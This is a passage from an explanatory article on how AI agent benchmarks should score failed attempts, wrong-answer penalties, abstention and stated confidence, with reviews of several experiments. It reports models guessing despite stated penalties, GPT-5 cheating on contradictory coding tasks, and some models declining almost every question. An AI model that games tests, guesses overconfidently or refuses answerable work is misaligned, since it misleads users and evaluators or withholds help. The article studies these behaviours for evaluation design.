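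The second agent is more useful if the user has a perfect checker, because the user can discard its failures. Otherwise the first agent is better, at least if its user knows which half it can solve.

Most checkers are in between. Suppose an agent produces a correct program 2% of the time, and a set of tests accepts every correct program but also 1% of wrong ones. The tests then accept 2.98% of all programs, and only 67% of those are correct. More attempts don't raise that share. If the agent gets 50 tries and submits the first program the tests accept, it submits a correct program in 52% of runs and a faulty one in 26%. In the other 22%, no program passes.

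This gets worse as tasks get harder. If the agent has no chance of writing a correct program, 50 tries still produce a false success, an incorrect program that is accepted, about 39% of the time. If the harm from a false success outweighs the benefit of a real one, the best number of tries may be small or even zero.

### When other people pay for the errors

Maintainers of open-source software have had to deal with submissions that are free to send but take a lot of work to review. The curl project, which makes a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay people who reported security flaws. In July 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that about a fifth of that year's reports were AI-written junk, and that only about 5% of all reports had described a real vulnerability. Each report took three or four members of a small volunteer team at least half an hour.

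At those rates, the team had to reject about 19 reports for every real one. Even if only three people each spent half an hour on every false report, rejecting 19 took more than 28 hours of work. Someone who sent a false report lost almost nothing and might earn a reward, so sending one made sense for the same reason that guessing does on a benchmark with no penalty for wrong answers. Stenberg considered a refundable fee for each report but thought it unfriendly for an open project. Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

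A benchmark that counted only real flaws found would rank an agent with ten discoveries and 200 false alarms above one with nine discoveries and no false alarms. The second agent would be far better for curl's volunteers. AIxCC's accuracy multiplier addresses this, but it seems generous toward the first few errors when a person has to read each one.

A better checker can sometimes remove the conflict. A program can run a proof of vulnerability and check whether the software crashes, so people don't have to review false ones. Judging whether a patch is sound or whether a crash matters for security is harder to automate, so a penalty for errors is still useful for those tasks.

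### Matching the rule to the purpose

An evaluator can choose among these rules by considering what a failed attempt would do in the situation the benchmark represents, and whom it would affect. If a failure would only use some computing time, attempts should be free and the report should state how much computing time they used. If each failure would harm a user or take up hours of a stranger's time, the score should fall with each one.

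| Question | Who pays for a failed attempt | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Could an attacker succeed with this agent? | The attacker, and often very little | Free attempts; realistic defences; pass@k for several values of k |
| Can it find a proof that a program can check? | Whoever buys the computation | Free attempts, with the cost reported |
| Can it debug from test results? | The developer, in time | A generous cap or small price, with useful feedback |
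| Can it work unattended? | The user | One submission per run; the chance that all runs succeed |
| Should a project accept its bug reports? | The maintainers | A charge for each false report |

Some benchmarks serve more than one of these purposes. Their designers can publish every submission, so that a security researcher can calculate pass@k and a maintainer can count the false alarms. But an agent told that wrong submissions carry no penalty may send guesses that it would otherwise withhold. Subtracting points afterwards cannot show how the agent would have behaved if it had been told about a penalty, so a benchmark that needs both measurements has to run the agent with and without one.

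## Setting the penalty for a wrong answer

A wrong-answer penalty lowers an agent's score only when its answer is wrong, whereas a per-attempt penalty applies to every submission. This suits tasks that allow a single submission, where the agent must either answer or report that it has no answer. The size of the penalty determines how confident the agent should be before it answers.

### From penalty to threshold

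With a penalty of L, an answer that has probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L. Answering beats abstaining when this is greater than zero, so p must be greater than (1 − p)L. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, and the agent should therefore answer only if

p > t, where t = L/(1 + L).

The value t is the confidence threshold. With L = 3, for example, an agent needs three correct answers to make up for one error, so it should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

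| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues use these four penalties in an experiment and credit the general approach to C. K. Chow, an engineer who studied machines that read printed characters. In 1970 Chow showed that such a machine should skip a character if the probability of its best reading is below a fixed threshold, which depends on how bad an error is compared with a skip. No other rule makes fewer errors while skipping the same share of characters.

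An evaluator can create the same incentive without taking points away, by giving t points for an abstention and 0 for an error. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, an agent should answer only if it is more than 75% sure, as with a penalty of 3. Subtracting t and dividing by 1 − t converts this score into the one with a penalty. With t = 0.75, the scores of 1 for a correct answer, 0.75 for an abstention and 0 for an error become 1, 0 and −3. The conversion is the same for every model, so the ranking doesn't change.

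Kalai and colleagues prefer the reward because the threshold is easier to see. The reward also works on benchmarks whose scores can't fall below zero. But it makes a leaderboard harder to read, since a model that abstains on every question scores 75% instead of 0.

### A century of exam deductions

Examiners have been deducting points for wrong answers since about 1920. On a multiple-choice question with k options, the usual deduction is 1/(k − 1) of a point. With five options, a blind guess gains 1 point a fifth of the time and loses a quarter of a point otherwise, for an average of zero.

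A student who can rule out two of the five options should still guess, because a one-in-three chance of being right has an expected score of 1/3 − (2/3 × 1/4), or about 0.17 points. In general this deduction gives a threshold of 1/k, which is 20% for five options. It removes the expected gain from blind guessing but still rewards answers that are probably wrong. On an open-ended question with almost unlimited possible answers, the formula makes the penalty almost zero. An evaluator who wants an agent to withhold doubtful answers on such questions has to base the penalty on the harm an error would do.

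The formula also treats every wrong answer as a blind guess. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of scoring methods, reports that this has been the main criticism of the formula since its first version appeared, because students often have partial knowledge, and whether they use it depends partly on their personality. If a student can narrow each of 30 four-option questions down to two options, answering is worth a third of a point per question on average, so a cautious student who leaves all 30 blank gives up an average of ten points.

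Dutch medical students used to take 200-question tests that penalized wrong answers and let them choose a "question mark" option for zero points. In 2022 their schools switched to a test that adapts its difficulty to the student and has no such option. *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* (van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues, 2025) compared the results of 5,914 students who had taken both. Among students with the same score on the old test, those who had chosen the question mark more often generally did better on the new one. The association was strongest in the first year, when choosing it one standard deviation more often went with a score about half a standard deviation higher. By the fifth year, the association was less than half as large.

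The likely explanation is that cautious students had been skipping questions they partly knew. But the students took most of the old tests a year before the new ones, and some groups of fifth-year students showed the opposite pattern.

Removing the penalty also has a drawback, because lucky guesses add noise. *The don't know option in progress testing* describes this as a choice between bias and random error. Examiners can reduce the noise by asking more questions, but under a penalty, a cautious student has just as much reason to hold back on a longer test. *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, a simulation study from October 2026, notes that there is limited evidence for the common assumption that penalties make pass/fail decisions more accurate.

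The SAT, an American university entrance exam, used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question. The College Board, which runs the exam, dropped the deduction in 2016 so that students would give their best answer to every question without worrying about losing points.

These findings apply only partly to AI. Examiners usually want to measure knowledge, so a student's attitude to risk distorts the result. But *The effect of the attitude towards risk/ambiguity on examination grades*, a study of Portuguese medical students, points out that some examiners also want to teach future doctors to recognise what they don't know. Evaluators of AI agents often care most about this second aim. When they do, the test should also measure an agent's willingness to answer.

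### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, applies a penalty of L = 1 in its knowledge test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and an abstention earns 0. The overall score runs from −100 to 100, and a model does best by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure.

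The most accurate model does not always have the highest score. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 57%, but its penalised score of 20 put it third, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (33) and Claude Opus 4.7 (26). The 37-point difference implies that GPT-5.5 got about 37% of the questions wrong and abstained or gave a partial answer on only about 6%.

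Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current 3,000-question version on both accuracy, at 79%, and penalised score, at 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. A year earlier, only four of 40 models had a penalised score above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. It is easy to mistake for the share of a model's answers that are wrong. Suppose two models each get 20 questions out of 100 wrong. One gets 70 right and abstains on 10, so its hallucination rate is 20/30, or 67%. The other gets 20 right and abstains on 60, so its rate is 20/80, or 25%. The second model has a much lower hallucination rate,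 but half the answers it gives are wrong, compared with 22% for the first.

A model can also get a low hallucination rate by hardly ever answering. The lowest rate that Artificial Analysis recorded in June 2026 was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best penalised score, but its published scores imply that it got about 12% of the questions wrong and failed to answer about 9% fully, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly 57%.

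The definition causes a further problem when Artificial Analysis combines its tests into one overall index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains that the index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the absence of hallucination a weight of 5%, instead of using the penalised score. Suppose a model with Fable 5.2's results replaces one abstention per hundred questions with a correct answer. Its accuracy rises from 79% to 80%, which adds 0.10 points to the index. But its hallucination rate rises from 12/21 to 12/20, because the same 12 wrong answers are divided by fewer responses that were not correct, and this subtracts about 0.14 points. The model's overall score therefore falls even though it answers more questions correctly and makes no new errors. The effect is tiny, but the simple penalised score avoids it.

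### When saying nothing wins

A model that always abstains scores zero under any penalty, so it can beat a useful model whose score is negative. Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks. The bold agent solves 60, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 10. The careful agent solves 45, gets 5 wrong and abstains on 50.

| Agent | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 60 | 30 | −30 | −210 |
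| Careful | 45 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The careful agent scores higher than the bold one once the penalty exceeds 0.6. The bold agent scores lower than the silent one once the penalty exceeds 2, which is the bold agent's ratio of correct answers to errors. By the same calculation, GPT-5.5's results on AA-Omniscience score higher than answering nothing only for penalties below about 1.5, and Claude Fable 5.2's only for penalties below about 6.6.

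Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA's factual questions to four leading models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four scored below zero both when a wrong answer lost 3 points and when it lost 9, even though the prompt stated the scoring rule.

Whether the silent model should win depends on what the user does with an answer. A programmer with good tests can discard the bold agent's 30 failures in a few minutes and keep 60 working repairs, so a penalty of 3 is too high for that programmer. Someone who acts on every answer without checking may be better off with no answers.

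An evaluator can estimate L by comparing a right answer and a wrong answer with an abstention. Suppose a customer-service agent saves a colleague ten minutes when it resolves a request correctly, and adds thirty minutes to the colleague's work when it gets one wrong. L is then 30/10 = 3, and the agent should abstain on any request it is less than 75% sure of. If mistakes take two minutes to undo, L is 0.2 and the threshold drops to 17%.

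No single penalty suits every use, or even every mistake within one use. Kalai and colleagues observe that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. A benchmark of general knowledge contains questions of both kinds. Its designers can still publish the numbers of correct answers, errors and abstentions, so that readers can apply their own penalty, at least if it is close to the one the benchmark used.

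### Wrong answer keys

A high penalty also requires a very accurate grader. If 1% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a correct answer has only a 99% chance of getting the point. With L = 99, its expected score is 0.99 − (0.01 × 99) = 0, so the model gains nothing by answering. If a share e of the keys is wrong, the expected score of a correct answer is 1 − e(1 + L).

| Share of wrong keys | Value of a true answer at L = 1 | At L = 3 | At L = 9 | Penalty that makes it worthless |
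|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 99 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 19 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 9 |

Such error rates are realistic. In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder compared the answer keys of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects, with the answers of 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that on 69 of 5,406 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer and it differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these questions, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63.

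One question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. The answer key lists both as falling. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right because GDP counts only what a country produces. With a penalty of 9, each model would have lost 9 points for this correct answer.

The 63 wrong keys are 1.2% of the questions, but the true share is higher. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) introduced an expert review that had already corrected 85 keys in the same set, and the 12 models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of those wrong keys. Adding the 29 new errors that Yue and Vance found gives at least 114 wrong keys, or 2.1%. At that rate, a penalty of 9 lowers the expected score for a true answer by about a fifth, and a penalty of 46 lowers it to about zero.

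Questions can also be ambiguous rather than wrong. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) cites a "common sense" question about the possible subject of a self-referential book by someone called Kramer. The expected answer, "coffee table", makes sense only to people who remember an episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld*.

Such flaws may matter little when a benchmark counts only correct answers. For *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited 612 medical questions, and a second reviewer, told to defend the published answer keys, confirmed problems in 125 of them. Removing those questions raised every model's accuracy by two or three points but barely changed the ranking of 12 models.

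But the flaws were concentrated among the questions that the models appeared to find hardest. Of the 107 audited questions that all 12 models missed, at least 59 were flawed. As models improve, flawed questions make up more of their remaining errors. If 2% of the answer keys in AA-Omniscience were wrong, they could account for about a sixth of Claude Fable 5.2's recorded errors. A penalty increases the damage to the scores of models that answer flawed questions, while a less knowledgeable model that abstains on them loses nothing.

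Evaluators who want a high penalty therefore need to check their answer keys first, especially where several strong models agree on a different answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that it had revised ambiguous and erroneous questions for the October 2026 version of its test. The same problem arises in agent benchmarks when hidden tests reject a correct fix, for instance because they require a specific error message.

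### When an agent abstains

A model that answers questions abstains by saying "I don't know", but an agent has more options. It can report that it could not reproduce a bug, ask for a password it needs, or refuse to continue because the instructions contradict each other. It can also submit a repair that fixes two of three faults and say which one remains. Most agent benchmarks score the first three the same as a broken submission, and many score the partial repair that way too.

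A few benchmarks give credit for stopping. OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer, includes about 30 impossible tasks among its 369, and an agent passes these by saying they can't be done. The Decision Index from Artificial Analysis includes When2Call, an NVIDIA test in which the right response is sometimes to ask for a missing detail or to say that none of the available tools can help.

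Other benchmarks give zero for seriously flawed work but no credit for abstaining. FrontierCode 2.0, which tests changes to real software projects, gives zero to any change that fails an essential check. A legal benchmark from the company Harvey gives zero to a document that contains a serious fabrication, even if it meets every requirement. Because an agent that submits nothing also gets zero, neither rule discourages a doubtful submission.

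Partial credit gives an agent a reason to be careful if a mistake forfeits it. AutomationBench-AA, a test of office tasks, scores an agent by the share of objectives it completes, but gives zero for the whole task if the agent breaks a safety rule. Suppose an agent has completed six of ten objectives and is considering a step that will either complete the other four or break a rule. Stopping earns 0.6 points, while the risky step earns 1 point with probability p and otherwise 0, so the agent should take the step only if p is greater than 60%. A penalty of 1.5 points for a wrong answer would set the same threshold on a test that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining. An agent that has completed no objectives still has no reason to be careful, because it has no points to lose.

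Crediting abstention creates the opposite risk, that an agent will give up too easily. An agent that declared every OSWorld task impossible would pass about 8% of them. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues reported that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Many of these tasks ask for something the airline's policy forbids, so for those the grader only checked that the database had not changed.

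Evaluators can give credit for "impossible" only on tasks that are impossible, and include enough solvable tasks that an agent can't score well by always declining. They can also require a reason that the grader can check. An agent that reports a contradiction between a test and its specification should name the test, and one that asks for a password should get it and then have to finish the task.

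A wrong-answer penalty alone doesn't reward an agent for giving up early, because the threshold for submitting applies to its final answer, not its first idea. An agent may be only 40% sure of a repair after reading the code. With L = 1, it should abstain at that point, but if an hour of testing would make it 90% sure, testing raises its expected score from 0 to 0.8. The incentive to keep working is weaker if computing time also lowers the score, or if the reward for abstaining is so high that further work can add little.

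Coverage, the share of tasks on which an agent submits something, shows how often the agent gives up but not whether it was right to do so. An evaluator can check this by asking for a best attempt on every task the agent declined. Suppose it declined 40 tasks, and 30 of the extra attempts pass. With L = 1, submitting them would have earned 30 − 10 = 20 points, so the agent was too cautious. If only 8 pass, it would have lost 24 points, so it was right to stop. These extra attempts should not count toward the score, since otherwise the agent could abstain first and guess later without penalty.

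## Whether models follow a penalty stated in the prompt

If an evaluator applies a penalty only after a test, it can change the scores, and perhaps which model a developer releases, but not what a model does during the test. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, and call such a question an open rubric.

For a 75% threshold, they add two sentences after the question. The first is an instruction to abstain if the model's probability of being correct is below 75%, and the second sets the score for abstaining at 75% of the score for a correct answer. For a test with no penalty, they instruct the model never to abstain and to make its best guess. With these instructions, the model doesn't have to work out how much an error matters. An evaluator can also ask the same questions at several thresholds to see whether the model adjusts.

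### Four leading models on SimpleQA

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues asked four leading models every SimpleQA question, first without a rule and then with stated rules equivalent to penalties of L = 0, 1, 3 and 9. They ran each model with and without a consistency check, in which the model answers each question twice independently and then judges whether its answers agree. If they agree, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The rule for L = 0 forbids abstaining, so under that rule the model instead picks the better of its two answers.

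The table gives the average score per question for the two lower penalties.

| Model | Consistency check | No rule stated, L = 0 | No rule stated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | No | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
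| Grok 4 | No | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

When the prompt doesn't state the rule, the check lowers every model's plain accuracy by 3 to 13 points. Judging from GPT-5's scores, the check removed about 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per hundred questions. A team that looked only at accuracy would still reject it. When the prompt states the rule, the check raises every model's score at every penalty.

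Some of this improvement has little to do with stating the rule. At L = 1, the check also helps when the prompt doesn't include the scoring rule, so a penalty alone would make the check worth adopting. At L = 0, it helps because it now chooses between answers and no longer withholds any. The effect of stating the rule is clearer in the rows without the check. In those rows, at L = 1, GPT-5's score rises from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, so both models were adjusting to the rule.

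In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored lower at L = 3 and L = 9 than they would have by always abstaining. So fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave at L = 3 were right, and fewer than 90% at L = 9. Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence, but a model could also get these scores by estimating its chances well and then ignoring the threshold.

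### Abstaining without following the threshold

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried to separate abstaining from following a stated threshold. For a model to follow a threshold, abstaining must be an available reply, the model must compare the threshold with a probability of being correct, and it must have a usable estimate of that probability and use it in the comparison. An instruction that names the abstention reply meets only the first requirement, but it can raise the abstention rate by itself.

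Moon, an independent researcher, tested 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from four openly published model families. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so they were far smaller than those in the table above. The questions came from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. On 500 of these questions, Moon added one line to the stated rule: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." At a threshold of 75%, this line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

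| Share of questions on which the model abstained | No rule | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 checkpoints, without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| 12 checkpoints, with the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B, without the line | 7% | 19% | 17% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B, with the line | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, without the line | 9% | 66% | 67% | 66% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, with the line | 57% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

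An abstention rate that is already 93% can't rise much. But the larger Qwen and OLMo models had lower rates that could have risen further, and they hardly did. Without the line, the 12 checkpoints abstained slightly less at the stricter thresholds.

Moon also checked individual questions for decisions that no consistent policy could produce. For example, a model might decline to name a film's director when the threshold is 75% but answer when it is 90%. Under a consistent policy, it would have to be both less than 75% sure and more than 90% sure. Without the extra line, the checkpoints reversed themselves this way on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one did so on 40%. A few of these reversals could be noise, and a stated threshold might itself change how sure a model is.

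Passing this check is weak evidence that a model follows the stated threshold. With the extra line, reversals nearly disappeared because the models declined almost everything at every threshold. The final version of OLMo 3 7B declined 483 of the 500 questions even at 50%. When it had to answer those questions, it got 32% of them right, so many of its refusals were reasonable. A test that reported only the abstention rate would make this model look very careful, although the threshold had almost no effect on whether it answered.

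To test the second requirement, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability was 80%, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the checkpoints averaged 0.04. They averaged 0.18 when Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers. Qwen3-14B reached 0.46 when shown its own answer, but its abstention on real questions still rose by only about 3 points.

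The third requirement was harder to test. Moon compared the questions models declined with the ones they seemed least sure of, but the result depended on the grader and on how Moon treated answers that differed between prompts.

### What moves abstention in other experiments

Larger models are also better at doing the arithmetic than at applying it to their own answers. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, multiple-choice questions with stated payoffs. In one condition, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When the same payoffs applied to a pure gamble, with no question to answer, they refused 93% to 99% of the time.

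One possible remedy is to split up the task. Wu and colleagues used three separate calls to have the models answer, estimate their confidence and decide whether to submit. With an 8-point penalty for wrong answers, the average GPQA score rose from −3.47 to −1.31 per question, a large gain but still worse than refusing every question. Asking for the same three steps in a single prompt gave no consistent benefit. When the payoffs made even a blind guess worthwhile, the three-call method lowered scores because the models still refused some questions.

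The size of the penalty seems to matter very little. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces RiskEval, a test whose prompts state a penalty of up to 100 points per error. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. Ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, still answered almost every question, even on the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

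The models answered even when their own stated confidence was too low to justify it. At penalties of 10 or more, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident, but GPT-5-mini's stated confidence on HLE averaged 67%. Its decisions matched its stated confidence only 26% of the time. The RiskEval prompt may have contributed to this, since it also includes the instruction to "provide your best answer", which could read as a request to answer regardless.

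In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a reward for abstaining has much more effect than a penalty for errors. The I-CALM prompt states the points for each outcome, asks the model for its confidence and adds some principles about honesty. A test of extreme payoffs with GPT-5-mini started from 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, so answering had a higher expected score than abstaining only above 70% confidence. With these payoffs, about 42% of the answers the model gave were wrong. Multiplying the penalty by 100 left that share at about 42%, while multiplying the reward for abstaining by 100 cut it to 28.5%.

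Even then, GPT-5-mini had become more cautious but wasn't following the rule. A model should never answer if abstaining earns 40 points and a correct answer earns 1, but with those payoffs GPT-5-mini still answered about two thirds of the questions it was able to get right.

Raising the threshold had no effect on Moon's checkpoints, which is puzzling because the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' wording is itself a reward for abstaining. Moon suggests that models respond more to whether abstaining earns anything than to how much it earns. The range may also matter, since Moon raised the reward from 0.5 to 0.9, while Zong and colleagues raised it a hundredfold.

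The best evidence that models can use a stated confidence threshold comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Princeton (2026). They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple choice and varied the threshold from 0 to 100%. They prompted each model to choose an answer, silently rate its chance of being right, and reply "5" to abstain if that chance was below the threshold. All four models tested abstained more as the threshold rose, and they abstained mostly where their measured confidence was low.

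Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence causes abstention by altering confidence inside one model, Gemma 3 27B. They found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished confident answers from doubtful ones, then added or subtracted it while the model worked. The abstention rate ranged from 7% when they raised confidence to 66.5% when they lowered it. At least this model, then, has an internal confidence signal and uses it in deciding whether to abstain. But models followed the stated thresholds only loosely. As Moon points out, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%, although a random choice among four options is right 25% of the time.

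### Size, reasoning or wording

Model size explains some of the disagreement. The large models tested by Kalai et al. and Kumaran et al. responded to the threshold, but Moon's small models didn't. In three of Moon's model families, the larger version also responded more when the prompt supplied the probability. However, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, both from leading labs, ignored the penalties in RiskEval.

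Extended reasoning before the answer doesn't solve the problem either. The two models in RiskEval that reason this way behaved like the rest. Wu and colleagues tested two more, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on GPQA with a penalty of 8. The models scored −1.74 and −1.41 per question with the rule stated in one prompt, and −0.52 and −0.23 with three separate calls, so they still needed the task divided up for them.

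Wording has the best support, because several experiments changed the wording while keeping the model the same. The prompt that worked on GPT-4o failed on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%, and the researchers used the one that produced the most abstention. Their result for Gemma shows that some wording works, but an evaluator who tries only one wording might well conclude that the model can't follow a threshold.

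Moon found a similar spread at a fixed threshold of 75%. Two paraphrases of the same rule led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A sentence that allowed the model to say "I don't know" but gave no threshold led to a rate of 55%. Zong and colleagues also tried a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Llama-3-8B then answered 0.2% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70%.

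The type of question also matters. With no rule stated, GPT-5-mini left most SimpleQA questions unanswered but only 3% of PopQA questions, and it answered nearly every HLE question under a penalty of 100. No one has yet tested the same large models with all of these prompts on the same questions, so wording is the most likely main cause of the differences, but this has not been established.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

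Developers can also use a program, instead of the model, to decide which answers to submit. The model answers every question, and the program measures the model's confidence in each answer and withholds any answer whose confidence is below a threshold. Raising the threshold then cannot increase the number of answers submitted.

Moon measured confidence by showing a model its own answer in a fresh conversation, asking whether it was correct, and recording the probability that the model assigned to "True". These raw probabilities were so unreliable that, at a threshold of 75%, using them directly scored worse than always abstaining. Moon therefore recalibrated them on questions with known answers. For example, if only 70% of the answers that the model rated at 95% are correct, the program treats a rating of 95% as 70%.

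With this correction, the 12 checkpoints answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. With the "I abstain" line, they answered 7% to 9% at every threshold. At 50%, where a wrong answer loses 1 point, the external threshold earned about 18 points per hundred questions, compared with 5 for the line. At 75%, the difference was too small to be sure of. At 90%, the external threshold scored slightly higher than the line, but barely higher than answering nothing.

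The gain at the 50% threshold depended on calibrating with the same kind of question as the test. When Moon calibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA at a threshold of 75%, the program answered 29% of questions and scored worse than constant abstention. It also scored about 28 points per hundred questions below the "I abstain" line. A reading that was reliable on ordinary trivia was evidently too high for obscure facts. Calibrating on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA made the program too cautious, which did less harm. At 50%, it still beat the "I abstain" line by about 21 points per hundred questions.

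A developer who moves to a new kind of task therefore needs new questions with known answers, though perhaps not many. For the final version of OLMo 3 7B at a threshold of 75%, 100 such questions were too few to do better than always abstaining, but 200 were enough.

Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to the confidence that models stated in words, without recalibrating it. This raised all ten models' scores on HLE at penalties of 10 or more, but every score stayed below zero. Gemini 3 Flash's average stated confidence on HLE was 89%, far above its accuracy, so a program that relies on such figures will let many wrong answers through.

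A score from this method measures the model and the filtering program together. That is fine for a company that will deploy both, but an evaluator can't tell from the score whether the model would withhold answers without the program.

### Users who never state a threshold

People rarely tell an AI system how sure it should be before answering, so a test that states a confidence threshold could measure a skill that ordinary use rarely requires. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests with no stated rule are closer to real use. They add that if evaluators chose suitable penalties for each question, such tests could measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be, though comparing different harms is difficult.

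They reply that people also guess more in exams than in everyday life, because people know when they are taking an exam and how the examiner will mark it. A model that sees no scoring rule lacks this information, and if developers select it for accuracy, it will guess everywhere. Stating the rule would let a model guess when a test rewards guessing and be more careful otherwise.

This reply depends on a model that guesses on request being careful when nobody mentions scoring. GPT-5-mini behaved this way on SimpleQA, where it abstained often until the prompt told it to guess, but Moon's checkpoints abstained on only 4% of questions when the prompt stated no rule. An evaluator who adopts open rubrics therefore also needs to run the questions with no scoring rule in the prompt. A company can state a threshold for its users in an agent's standing instructions, but the threshold will help only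 if the agent follows it.

### Long agent tasks

All of these experiments used short questions, many of them multiple choice. None gave the model tools or let it test its work before deciding whether to answer. An agent repairing software has a harder decision, because its chance of being right changes with every test it runs. It may also have read the scoring rule a hundred steps before it decides whether to submit.

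The nearest evidence comes from ImpossibleBench, where GPT-5 cheated far less on contradictory coding tasks when it could stop and ask for human help. That experiment let the model abstain, which is the first of Moon's requirements, but did not state any points for stopping or failing.

Cost is probably one reason for the gap. Kalai and colleagues' experiment on four models cost $2,779, which would cover about nine problems at the $300 budget that FrontierMath Erdős allows for each. An evaluator could still learn from a smaller experiment that gives an agent the same 50 repairs with stated penalties of 0, 1 and 3, running each several times because agents vary from run to run. If the agent follows the rule, it should submit fewer patches as the penalty rises, and at a penalty of 3 it should rarely submit a patch for a repair it usually declined at a penalty of 1.

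## Scoring the confidence an agent states

A stated penalty tests an agent at one confidence threshold, which the evaluator has to choose. The evaluator can instead ask the agent how likely its answer is to be correct, and base the score on both that probability and whether the answer is correct. This works only if the agent gets its highest expected score by stating its actual confidence.

### Rules that reward an honest probability

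Let q be the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The simplest rule, deducting the distance between q and y, rewards exaggeration. An agent that believes its answer has a 30% chance of being right loses 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 points on average if it states 30%, but only 0.3 if it states 0%.

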